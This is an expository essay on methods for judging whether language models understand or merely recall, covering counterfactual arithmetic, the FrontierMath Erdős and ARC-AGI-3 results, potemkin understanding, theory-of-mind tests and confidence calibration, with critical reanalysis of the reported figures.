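Base 9 has no digit 9, and its second column counts nines instead of tens. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) uses the sum 75 + 48. Five and eight make thirteen, which is one nine and four units, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. Seven, four and the carried 1 make twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 134. In base 10 the same sum would give 123, so a model that writes 123 has probably followed its usual procedure and ignored the instruction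 to use base 9.

A model might also fail because it doesn't know what base 9 is, so Wu and colleagues separately checked whether it could name the next number in each base. In base 9, 20 comes after 18. A model that passes this check but gets the sums wrong knows the rule in some form but fails to apply it.

According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 eleven counterfactual tasks. The models showed some abstract ability to solve them but often relied on narrow procedures that did not carry over from the usual versions of the tasks. These models are now more than three years old, so the study is useful for its method but does not measure current ability.

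A lower score on the unusual version doesn't by itself show that the model recalls its answers to the usual one. People who learned to add in base 10 would presumably also make more mistakes in base 9, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand addition. Long practice makes the usual procedure quick and reliable, while an unfamiliar one takes more attention at every step. A much larger fall under similar conditions would distinguish a model from a person, so the test needs human results on both versions, as the respelled language puzzles do.

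The unusual version may also require an extra skill. Lewis and Mitchell gave models analogies between strings of letters, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", and then repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, which led Lewis and Mitchell to conclude that the models' success on the normal version depended on its similarity to training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) disputes this and attributes the failures to poor counting, not poor analogical reasoning. Finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet requires locating a position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are poor at counting. Letting a model run code to find the positions can separate the two skills, because the code does the counting while the model still has to work out the analogy.

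Malek and colleagues ran a milder test of the same kind on newer models. They asked the models to negate logical formulas and varied only the names in them. On the most deeply nested formulas, o1 was right 75% of the time when the names were single letters, 80% when they were words about films and 62% when they were random strings of 20 characters. Long random strings are hard to copy correctly, so the lower score may have little to do with logic.

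### Problems that nobody had solved

All the tests described so far start from something familiar. Transfer tests use a new kind of task, but outsiders can rarely confirm that it is new to the model. Unsolved problems in mathematics partly avoid this difficulty because a model can't have stored a proof that did not exist when the model was trained, although proving a theorem is still a familiar kind of task.

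*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A proof with a plausible but invalid step fails, so fluency alone is not enough.

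Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. It solved one of the first two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes were not due to luck on a single attempt. It solved two of the three later problems in one out of three attempts each.

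By 29 October 2026, the number of solved problems had risen to 17, counting solutions by both people and AI systems. Epoch AI credits many of these solutions to the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The models Epoch AI had tested by then all had training cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier, so they could not have learned these solutions in training. Models with later cutoffs could, so Epoch AI proposes to compare them only on problems that were still unsolved at their cutoffs.

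A model that could only recall solutions would have almost no chance of succeeding at this task. One verified proof is therefore stronger evidence against recall than any number of correct exam answers. Recall is not completely ruled out, because an old paper might contain a solution that nobody has recognised. But a model that found it would still have had to see that it applied and translate it into Lean.

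Other kinds of recall remain possible, and to some extent necessary, since mathematicians also use known results and methods to prove new theorems. Astra could draw on its training and on an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It could also submit a draft to Lean, see where it failed and try again for hours. The proof might owe much to both a well-chosen combination of known steps and trial and error, and the final text doesn't show how much each contributed. A proof of one conjecture is also a single case. To meet the working definition of understanding, the model would have to use the same ideas when someone changes the conjecture, and it might also have to explain them.

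Astra's 66 failures in the main test are much weaker evidence in the other direction. Mathematicians have failed to solve those problems too, and each of Astra's attempts had a fixed budget. Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it, so a model might have the idea for a proof but exhaust its budget before writing it out. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős conjecture, its proof in ordinary mathematical prose was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

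### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a new kind of task. It is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of general intelligence. The games have no instructions, so players have to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public with no special experience of puzzles, and people can solve all of them.

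A language model needs software, called a harness, to show it the state of the game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores on games outside the public set at four settings for how much the model reasons.

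| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the adapter, at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Blind trial and error is unlikely to explain this, because a player who only guessed would need many more moves than a person. A fluent description of a game would not win it either, because a player wins only by making moves that work. Astra's notes recorded the rules of each game in a compact code of its own, along with the positions of objects and the order of planned moves.

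Stored solutions are also an unlikely explanation, provided that the games stayed out of the training data. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because ARC Prize publishes other games of the same kind, and a developer could train a model on them or on imitations. A new game in a format the model knows is less unfamiliar than a game in a new format. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

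The choice of harness can also spoil comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through its own coverage. Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that Sol's score had tripled when the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed the conversation. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official harness.

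### Ability and the conditions of a test

Astra had the same parameters in both harnesses, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% can't reflect a difference in what it had learned. Its competence, or underlying ability, stayed the same while its performance changed. Similarly, a chess player who had to leave the room after every move and could keep only a short note would lose more games, even though they knew as much about chess as before.

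This makes successes and failures unequal as evidence. A success shows that the model has the ability once a tester has ruled out cues, recall and luck, but a failure shows that the ability is missing only if the test gave the model a fair chance to use it. Because a defender of a model could excuse any failure by blaming the test conditions, a reasonable rule is that the defender should name a specific obstacle, and that removing it should raise the score without giving away the answer. The provider adapter meets this rule because it preserves the model's own reasoning and adds nothing about the games.

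Which score is more relevant depends on the ability being tested. ARC Prize holds that a generally intelligent system should manage with the standard harness, in which the model has to decide what to write down. On that view, 62.7% is a fair measure of a broader ability that includes keeping good notes. The higher score is a better measure of whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

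A dispute in 2025 concerned this distinction. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. According to Malek and colleagues, the models' accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain size. They also report objections from C. Opus and Alex Lawsen and from Lawrence Chan that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the study may have ignored limits on how much text the models could produce. Opus and Lawsen first published their reply as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its objections legitimate.

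A test item with no solution is uninformative if the marking accepts only a solution, because every model scores zero whether or not it understands the puzzle. The item is useful only if the marking gives credit for proving, or at least saying, that no solution exists.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how a limit on output length can make a model's score collapse. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 12 discs take 4,095 moves and 13 take 8,191. If writing a move takes ten tokens and a model may produce 64,000 (both numbers are invented), it can list the moves for 12 discs but not for 13. Its score could therefore fall from 100% at 12 discs to zero at 13, although the same method solves both and the model may know it.

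Small slips can have a similar effect well before that limit. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and one wrong move spoils the answer. The chance of a perfect solution is then

$$P(n) = 0.999^{\,2^n - 1}$$

which is 88% for 7 discs, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12. The model's reliability on a single move never changes. A graph of its scores would still look as if it could solve the puzzle up to a certain size and then lost the ability.

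Neither calculation shows that the Apple results came about in this way. Malek and colleagues found a similar decline in their own tasks. In one, a model had to say which of four assignments of truth values made a logical formula true. OpenAI's o1 was right at least 98% of the time on formulas nested 4 deep but only 35% to 43% of the time at 12 deep, where guessing would give 25%. Malek and colleagues stress that the longer formulas are more tedious but not harder in principle. Besides accumulating slips, the models' written answers showed them looking for quick ways to eliminate options, or taking educated guesses instead of working through the formula. In a travel-planning task, some models tried a few routes at random and then declared that no valid route existed.

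If a model slips at one step, the rest of its method is still intact. If it guesses, it did not carry the method through, though it might still have been able to. To check, a tester can ask about each step separately. A model that then evaluates every part of a formula correctly has the necessary skill but doesn't sustain it over the whole task.

A model can score low for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. When models had to pick the negation of a formula from four options, DeepSeek-R1 was right only 15% of the time on formulas nested 4 deep but 82% of the time on formulas nested 12 deep, with the same single-letter names in both. A model that can negate the longer formulas can presumably negate the shorter ones, and 15% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The low score is more likely to come from a fault in the format of the model's answers, or in how the researchers collected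 them, than from an inability to do the logic.

For the Tower of Hanoi, a tester can avoid the limit on length by asking for a short program that prints the moves. A model would then no longer fail because of a slip in the nine-hundredth move. But programs for this puzzle are a standard exercise in programming courses, and the model might recall one, so the tester would have to add an unusual rule under which the standard program fails.

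## Explaining a concept and then using it

Textbooks and websites define a haiku or a zero-sum game in much the same words, so a language model can give a correct definition by recalling one. To test whether the model can also apply the concept, researchers ask it for a definition and then give it a task, such as picking out the haiku from several short poems. Teachers often skip the second step because pupils who explain a concept well can usually use it too.

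*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this shortcut is unsafe for models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to supply the last word of a third line so that it rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they do not. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no person would give this combination of answers.

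### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues start from the point that a few exam questions are enough for people, who misunderstand a subject in familiar ways. To make this precise, they take the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that gives each string the value 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains the interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings for which

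$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who judges every string in $S$ correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation of the whole concept. "Minimal" means that the guarantee would fail if the examiner dropped any string from $S$.

Suppose that people can misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think that any three lines totalling 17 syllables make a haiku. The table shows how each interpretation classifies four poems, described by the number of syllables in each line. The last row shows a misconception that no person has.

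| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 7-5-5 | 5-7-5, about a train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Valid | Not valid | Not valid | Valid |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Not valid | Valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables | Valid | Not valid | Valid | Valid |
| Model: 5-7-5, but never about trains | Valid | Not valid | Not valid | Not valid |

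The 5-8-5 poem and the 7-5-5 poem together form a keystone set. A person who rejects both has neither misconception. Neither poem is enough alone, because people with one of the two misconceptions would still judge it correctly. The model in the last row also rejects both, but it misjudges the haiku about a train. In the paper's terms, the model has potemkin understanding, and the train haiku is a potemkin, a string that the model misjudges despite passing the keystone test.

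Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are valid tests for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, where $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that models can have. A weaker condition is enough, namely that every model interpretation is also a human one:

$$\mathcal{F}_l \subseteq \mathcal{F}_h$$

If a model interpretation agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ and is also a human interpretation, then it is $f^*$, by the definition of a keystone set. This proof does not require models to be capable of every human mistake. For example, the haiku test would still work if no model ever expected eight syllables in the middle line.

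A test can be valid even when models have misconceptions that people lack, as long as those misconceptions make them fail it. For example, a model that accepted only poems with an even number of syllables would wrongly accept the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18, and so fail. Misconceptions threaten the test's validity when they produce correct answers on the keystone set but wrong answers elsewhere.

In their experiments, Mancoridis and colleagues use a correct definition as the only keystone for each concept. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students can memorise definitions and standard types of problem and pass exams without understanding much. If the post is right, some human interpretations match $f^*$ on the definition but not on the examples, so the definition is not a keystone even for people. A model that defined a concept and then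 misused it would still lack understanding in the working sense, but people also fail in this way.

### Thirty-two concepts

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define each one and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not cover 2026 models.

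The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task. In classification, they decided whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In generation, they wrote an example that also met extra constraints. In editing, they changed or completed an example so that it fit the concept or no longer did. The potemkin rate is based on the share of these tasks that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly.

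| Task | Reported rate | Wrong answers | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | 27% | 21% | 35% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 71% | 16% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 29% |

The last three columns give the share of wrong answers in each field, averaged over the seven models. The reported rate for classification differs from the share of wrong answers because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. With accuracy $a$, the rate is

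$$r = 2(1 - a)$$

A rate of 0.55 therefore means an accuracy of 72.5%, which is 55% of the way down from a perfect score to the score expected from guessing. The other two tasks have no comparable chance level, so their rates are plain error rates, and accuracy on them is 60%.

The LessWrong post suggests that the doubling inflates the results, and it halves the rates in all three columns to correct for this. Halving is correct for classification, but it makes the models look too good at generating and editing, with error rates of 20% instead of 40%. The game theory results confirm that the generation rates were never doubled. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a generation rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so it got every item wrong, not half of them.

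The conference version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues also has an inconsistent table. It gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but the seven models' rates average 0.55, which is the overall figure in the other version.

### Other reasons for a wrong answer

No people took the benchmark. Mancoridis and colleagues use selected examples to support their claim that people would not fail in this way, and some of these are persuasive. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but given sides of 7 and 2, it named an impossible length for the third. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked. But selected examples cannot show how often people would fail. Many people who can define an anacoluthon, a sudden break in grammatical structure, might still misclassify some examples or struggle to write one about gratitude without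 using adjectives. The LessWrong post includes a guess that people's error rate would be below 20% to 30%, and expresses regret that nobody measured it.

Some of the answers counted as correct are also open to dispute. For the psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a particular bias, and the majority view was used as the correct answer. In one post, a young man says his girlfriend hides her phone from him and worries that he is not good enough for her. Reasonable people could disagree about whether he shows "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that others have selfish motives.

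Suppose that each psychologist independently has an 80% chance of giving the best answer about a post. The majority of three would then give it 89.6% of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

A model that always gave the best answer would disagree with the other 10.4% of labels, for a potemkin rate of about 0.21. If the psychologists were right only 70% of the time, the rate would be 0.43. The seven models averaged 0.69 on these posts, so unreliable labels could explain part of the rate but probably not all of it. DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest that the labels contributed. In game theory, where a solver can work out the answer from the payoffs, its classification accuracy was 91%, the best of the seven. On the Reddit posts it was 59%, tied with Qwen2-VL for the lowest.

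When generating examples, the models did worst in game theory, where the extra constraints can be harder to meet than the concept is to understand. For a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random between actions, a model had to construct a game in which one player's equilibrium probabilities took specified values, which requires working backwards from those probabilities to the payoffs. A wrong answer might therefore come from an algebra mistake rather than a misunderstanding of equilibrium.

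One of the instructions a model could receive was impossible to follow. It asked for a symmetric game in which no number appeared twice among both players' payoffs combined. In a symmetric game, Player 1's payoff for playing A against B equals Player 2's payoff for playing B against A, so every payoff must appear at least twice. Every model would fail this item unless the marking program applied a looser rule than the instruction stated. The problem affects at most one of the nine game theory concepts, but game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing judgements, so how that field was tested strongly affects the overall results.

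### Slips and misconceptions

The framework gives each string one fixed verdict, which makes it hard to account for slips. Someone who knows what a haiku is may still miscount the syllables in "every" or "fire". If one such slip meant that a person's interpretation differed from $f^*$, hardly anyone would count as understanding haiku, and no short exam could prove that they did. The framework therefore has to treat human slips as noise, but the potemkin rate counts all of a model's slips as failures of understanding. A model with the right interpretation that slipped on 10% of items would have a rate of 0.10 for generation and 0.20 for classification.

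GPT-4o's failed rhyme may be a slip of this kind. It correctly judged that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme, so the mistake was in producing the word. GPT-4o had to choose that word without first writing out candidates and checking them, and "sitting soft" is a plausible phrase for a poem about a cat. It could have chosen "soft" because the phrase was fluent, even though it had the knowledge to reject the rhyme.

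Misconceptions and slips should produce different patterns of error. A person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables makes the same mistake in every haiku, while slips vary from poem to poem and often disappear on a second attempt. A tester could give a model each item several times and, as with the nested formulas, ask about each step separately. If the model counted syllables correctly but consistently rejected certain 5-7-5 poems, a misconception would be the better explanation.

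Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a longer keystone test would be more reliable. They required up to four correct classifications in addition to the definition, then counted how often a model that passed also got ten further questions right. In the proceedings version of their paper, this share rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, which they regard as a modest gain. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model with the right interpretation that made mistakes on 9% of questions would meet it only 39% of the time.

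The results still show that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor predictor of whether the model would use the concept correctly. This matters to anyone who relies on the model, whatever caused the failures. The results do not show how often the failures came from a misconception that no person could have.

### Models that grade their own answers

A model might fail because it has a mistaken but consistent notion of a concept, or because it applies conflicting notions on different occasions. To separate the two, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's verdict conflicted with what it had been asked to write, so 0 means full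 agreement and 1 is the score expected from random verdicts.

A second procedure started from MMLU exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers had it write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. They also had it write a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers, and any unexpected grade counted as a potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this error rate too and present the result as a lower bound on the true potemkin rate.

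| Model | Incoherence | Supposed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The incoherence scores are the easier of the two to interpret. GPT-4o's 0.64 means it contradicted itself on 32% of its examples, and in most of those cases it must have made a mistake in either writing or judging. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself on only about 1.5%, or roughly 5 of its 320 examples. But a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. Someone who thinks a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would write haiku that way, judge them correct, and get a perfect score of 0.

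The measured rate should be a lower bound on the true rate. If the grader rejects an answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and a model that understood the concept would have made neither mistake. The grader may also accept some wrong answers, which the measured rate does not include.

In the paper's own example, a model wrote a question about two people where the grandfather of one's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other's mother. It answered that they are third cousins, which is correct because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people. The same model then rejected this answer when grading it, so a correct answer was counted as a potemkin.

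Each item thus gives the model two chances to fail, once as solver and once as grader. Suppose that a model answers 95% of questions correctly but misgrades 15% of answers. It will reject 18.5% of its own answers:

$$0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 0.85 = 0.185$$

Doubling 0.185 gives 0.37, for a model that gets only 5% of the questions wrong. The argument supports at most the claim that something went wrong in 18.5% of cases. It does not apply to the doubled figure, which does not measure how much the model misunderstood.

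Even the undoubled figure may not be a lower bound on misunderstanding. The grading instructions were to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so a model might reject a correct answer because its explanation was careless. A model asked to add an error to an answer may also fail to do so. If it later grades the unchanged answer as correct, the grade is right but counts as a potemkin. If it does add an error, but in a date or a sum, missing that error later may be weak evidence that it misunderstands the concept the question tests.

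These altered answers could explain why o3-mini scored 0.03 on one measure and 0.66 on the other. A score of 0.66 means that 33% of its grades were unexpected. If half the answers were altered, o3-mini would get this score by accepting all its original answers and missing two-thirds of the subtle errors. Finding a small error in a fluent explanation is a different skill from recognising a slant rhyme. Separate results for original and altered answers would show whether this happened.

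The LessWrong post describes the same puzzle in DeepSeek's models. The reasoning model R1 was more coherent than V3 but had a higher potemkin rate. Across all nine models, the two measures correlate at about −0.5, so models that contradicted themselves more tended to have lower potemkin rates. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results show no sign of the convergent validity expected of two measures of the same failing. The incoherence score is still a useful measure of how consistently a model applies a concept, but the supposed lower bound is a poor basis for claims about understanding.

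### From a character's beliefs to her behaviour

A gap between stating something and using it also appears in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) distinguish explicit theory of mind, recognising a person's mental state, from applied theory of mind, using that state to predict or evaluate the person's behaviour.

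The clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories by Yuling Gu and colleagues. In one story, Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket cashier, and the crisps inside are mouldy. A model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould and what she will probably do next. For a third question, the model reads that Mary acted as an unaware person would and has to judge whether this was reasonable. Each question has two options, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

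Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about reasonableness, both well below chance. Someone who saw only its overall score of 51.5% might wrongly conclude that it was guessing throughout.

Llama scored below chance, systematically preferring what Mary would do if she knew about the mould. It may have answered from all the information in the story instead of only what Mary knew. It may also have favoured the more fluent continuation, since a story that mentions mould is likely to continue with someone discovering it. Differences in length and phrasing between the options could also have affected the result, because Saxena and colleagues selected the option with the highest total token probability.

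The 99.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. Every story is about someone who lacks a piece of information, so the correct answer to the first question is always "no", the person is not aware. A model with a fixed preference for "no" would get every answer right, whatever the story said. The same preference could lead it to call every action unreasonable, which is always wrong in this set. GPT-oss-20B, another open model, got 3.1% of the reasonableness questions right, which looks more like a fixed preference than an error of reasoning. Adding stories in which the person does know, such as one where Mary can see the mould through a clear bag, would remove this ambiguity.

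Gu and colleagues devised a reminder to help models apply what they recognise. The tester first asks about the mental state, then puts that question and the model's answer before the question about behaviour. With this reminder, Llama's accuracy on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The reminder gives the model only information it had already produced, so at least part of the original failure came from not using available information. But 63.2% is only 13 points above chance, and the reminder may have helped partly by making text about an unaware person more likely.

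Saxena and colleagues also gave Llama a solved example from a similar story. Accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but accuracy on reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A better grasp of what the characters know should have improved both. The example showed which type of behaviour counted as correct, so Llama may have learned to prefer that type of option. In another experiment, the researchers briefly trained a small part of the model on the solved example before each question and then undid the changes. This raised accuracy on behaviour to 37.1% alone and to 69.7% with the reminder, so the reminder accounted for most of the improvement.

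Reminders do not help with every task that involves mental states. DynToM, another of the four test sets in the study, follows two characters through five scenes and asks how their beliefs, emotions and intentions change. Even when the researchers gave the models a table with the correct mental states for every scene, overall accuracy was only 42.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. Guessing would score about 14%. Since the models already had the correct states, the difficulty must lie in comparing them or in handling the long question.

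The gap also varies by test and model. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters, accuracy on explicit questions ranged from 0.8 points lower to 8.5 points higher than on applied ones. On DynToM, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on applied questions than on explicit ones. These comparisons are less direct than SimpleToM's because the two kinds of question are not matched pairs about the same fact.

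All three models in the study are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For larger models, Saxena and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues, who found that leading models scored above 95% on mental states but below 50% on behaviour. With the reminder, GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and neither set of results shows whether the gap persists in the leading models of 2026.

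### Stating a theorem and applying it

The correct use of a concept is less open to dispute in mathematics than in literature or psychology. For *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 236 texts explaining concepts and 140 multiple-choice exercises from a Chinese textbook on advanced algebra. They translated the material into English themselves to reduce the chance that models had seen it in training. When GPT-4o failed an exercise because of a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the concept involved, and in most cases its description was correct and complete.

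One of their examples concerns the rational root theorem. Take a polynomial with whole-number coefficients,

$$a_n x^n + \dots + a_1 x + a_0$$

The rational root theorem applies to polynomials with integer coefficients. If a fraction $p/q$ in lowest terms is a root, meaning that the polynomial equals zero there, then $p$ divides the constant term and $q$ divides the leading coefficient. For example, $2x^2 + x - 3$ has the root $-3/2$, and 3 divides the constant term while 2 divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly, but when a problem swapped the roles of numerator and denominator, it followed the familiar pattern and gave the wrong answer.

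As with the altered riddles, GPT-4o may have recognised the outline of the theorem and missed the swap. A hurried student who knows the theorem might do the same. The example is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o did not check the statement against the theorem, but poor evidence that it could not have done so.

Gao and colleagues asked for descriptions only after GPT-4o had failed an exercise, which also limits what their finding can show. Every correct description therefore came with a failure to apply the concept. Suppose GPT-4o could describe 95% of concepts and solve 80% of exercises, with no connection between the two. It would then describe the concept correctly for about 95% of the exercises it failed and about 95% of those it solved. To measure whether a correct description predicts success, the researchers would also need descriptions for the exercises GPT-4o solved.

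Gao and colleagues then built a larger test of 1,110 quiz questions based on the textbook's concepts. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the questions, and GPT-4o filtered out poor ones. Three smaller models answered each question with its options in the original order and in three other orders. Under the stricter scoring, a model had to get all four versions right:

| Model | Original order | All four orders | All four, if errors were independent |
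|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3% | 45.9% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8% | 36.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8% | 20.3% | 4.0% |

Gao and colleagues take the lower scores as strong evidence that the models rely on shallow heuristics. But, as with reworded questions, the stricter rule lowers the score of any model that makes mistakes. The last column gives the score each model would get if it kept its original accuracy on every version and made its errors independently. All three models scored higher than that, so the fall alone does not show that the order of the options misled them. The average accuracy for each order would be more informative. Gao and colleagues also did not ask the models to state the concepts, so their test does not measure a gap between defining a concept and applying it.

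The researchers then trained models on quizzes of this kind. In some versions, they added the text of the relevant concept whenever a model had failed every attempt at a question. The different versions improved Qwen2-Math-7B's results on the textbook exercises by up to 9.3%, without the concept text at test time. Practice on questions from the same textbook could produce such an improvement by itself, so isolating the effect of the added text requires comparing models trained with and without it. A clear advantage for the added text would suggest that the models had been failing to apply concepts to problems, much as Llama failed to use what it had recognised about Mary.

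## What a model's confidence says about its evidence

At best, a model's confidence shows how likely its answer is to be right, though users often take it as a sign that the model has good evidence. Confidence can't separate recall from understanding, because a correctly remembered answer deserves as much confidence as one the model has worked out. It can also mislead users about whether the answer is right, as when a model gives the old answer to an altered riddle and reports 95% confidence.

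### Three ways to measure confidence

The first signal is *token probability*. On a multiple-choice question, the tester reads off the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose. For longer answers, the product of the token probabilities shrinks with every extra token, so testers often take the geometric mean instead:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{text before } t_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

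For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.71.

To measure *verbal confidence*, the tester asks the model to state a probability or to choose a label on a scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". This works with any chat model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities are hidden.

To measure *agreement*, the tester asks the same question several times. Suppose a model answers the question about the train from 14:10 to 16:45 ten times. It says "2 hours 35 minutes" four times, "155 minutes" three times, "two hours and thirty-five minutes" twice and "3 hours 35 minutes" once. A word-for-word comparison finds only 40% agreement, although nine of the answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how widely they are spread:

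$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, while the four separate wordings would give 1.28. An entropy of zero means all the answers have the same meaning.

Agreement between repeated answers is informative only if the model picks its tokens partly at random, because a model that always picks the most probable token will normally repeat itself however uncertain it is. Small samples can also mislead. A model that gives a particular answer 74% of the time will give it all ten times in about 5% of ten-answer tests.

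### Calibration and discrimination

A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). As Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the tester sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

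$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ answers. Zero is a perfect score.

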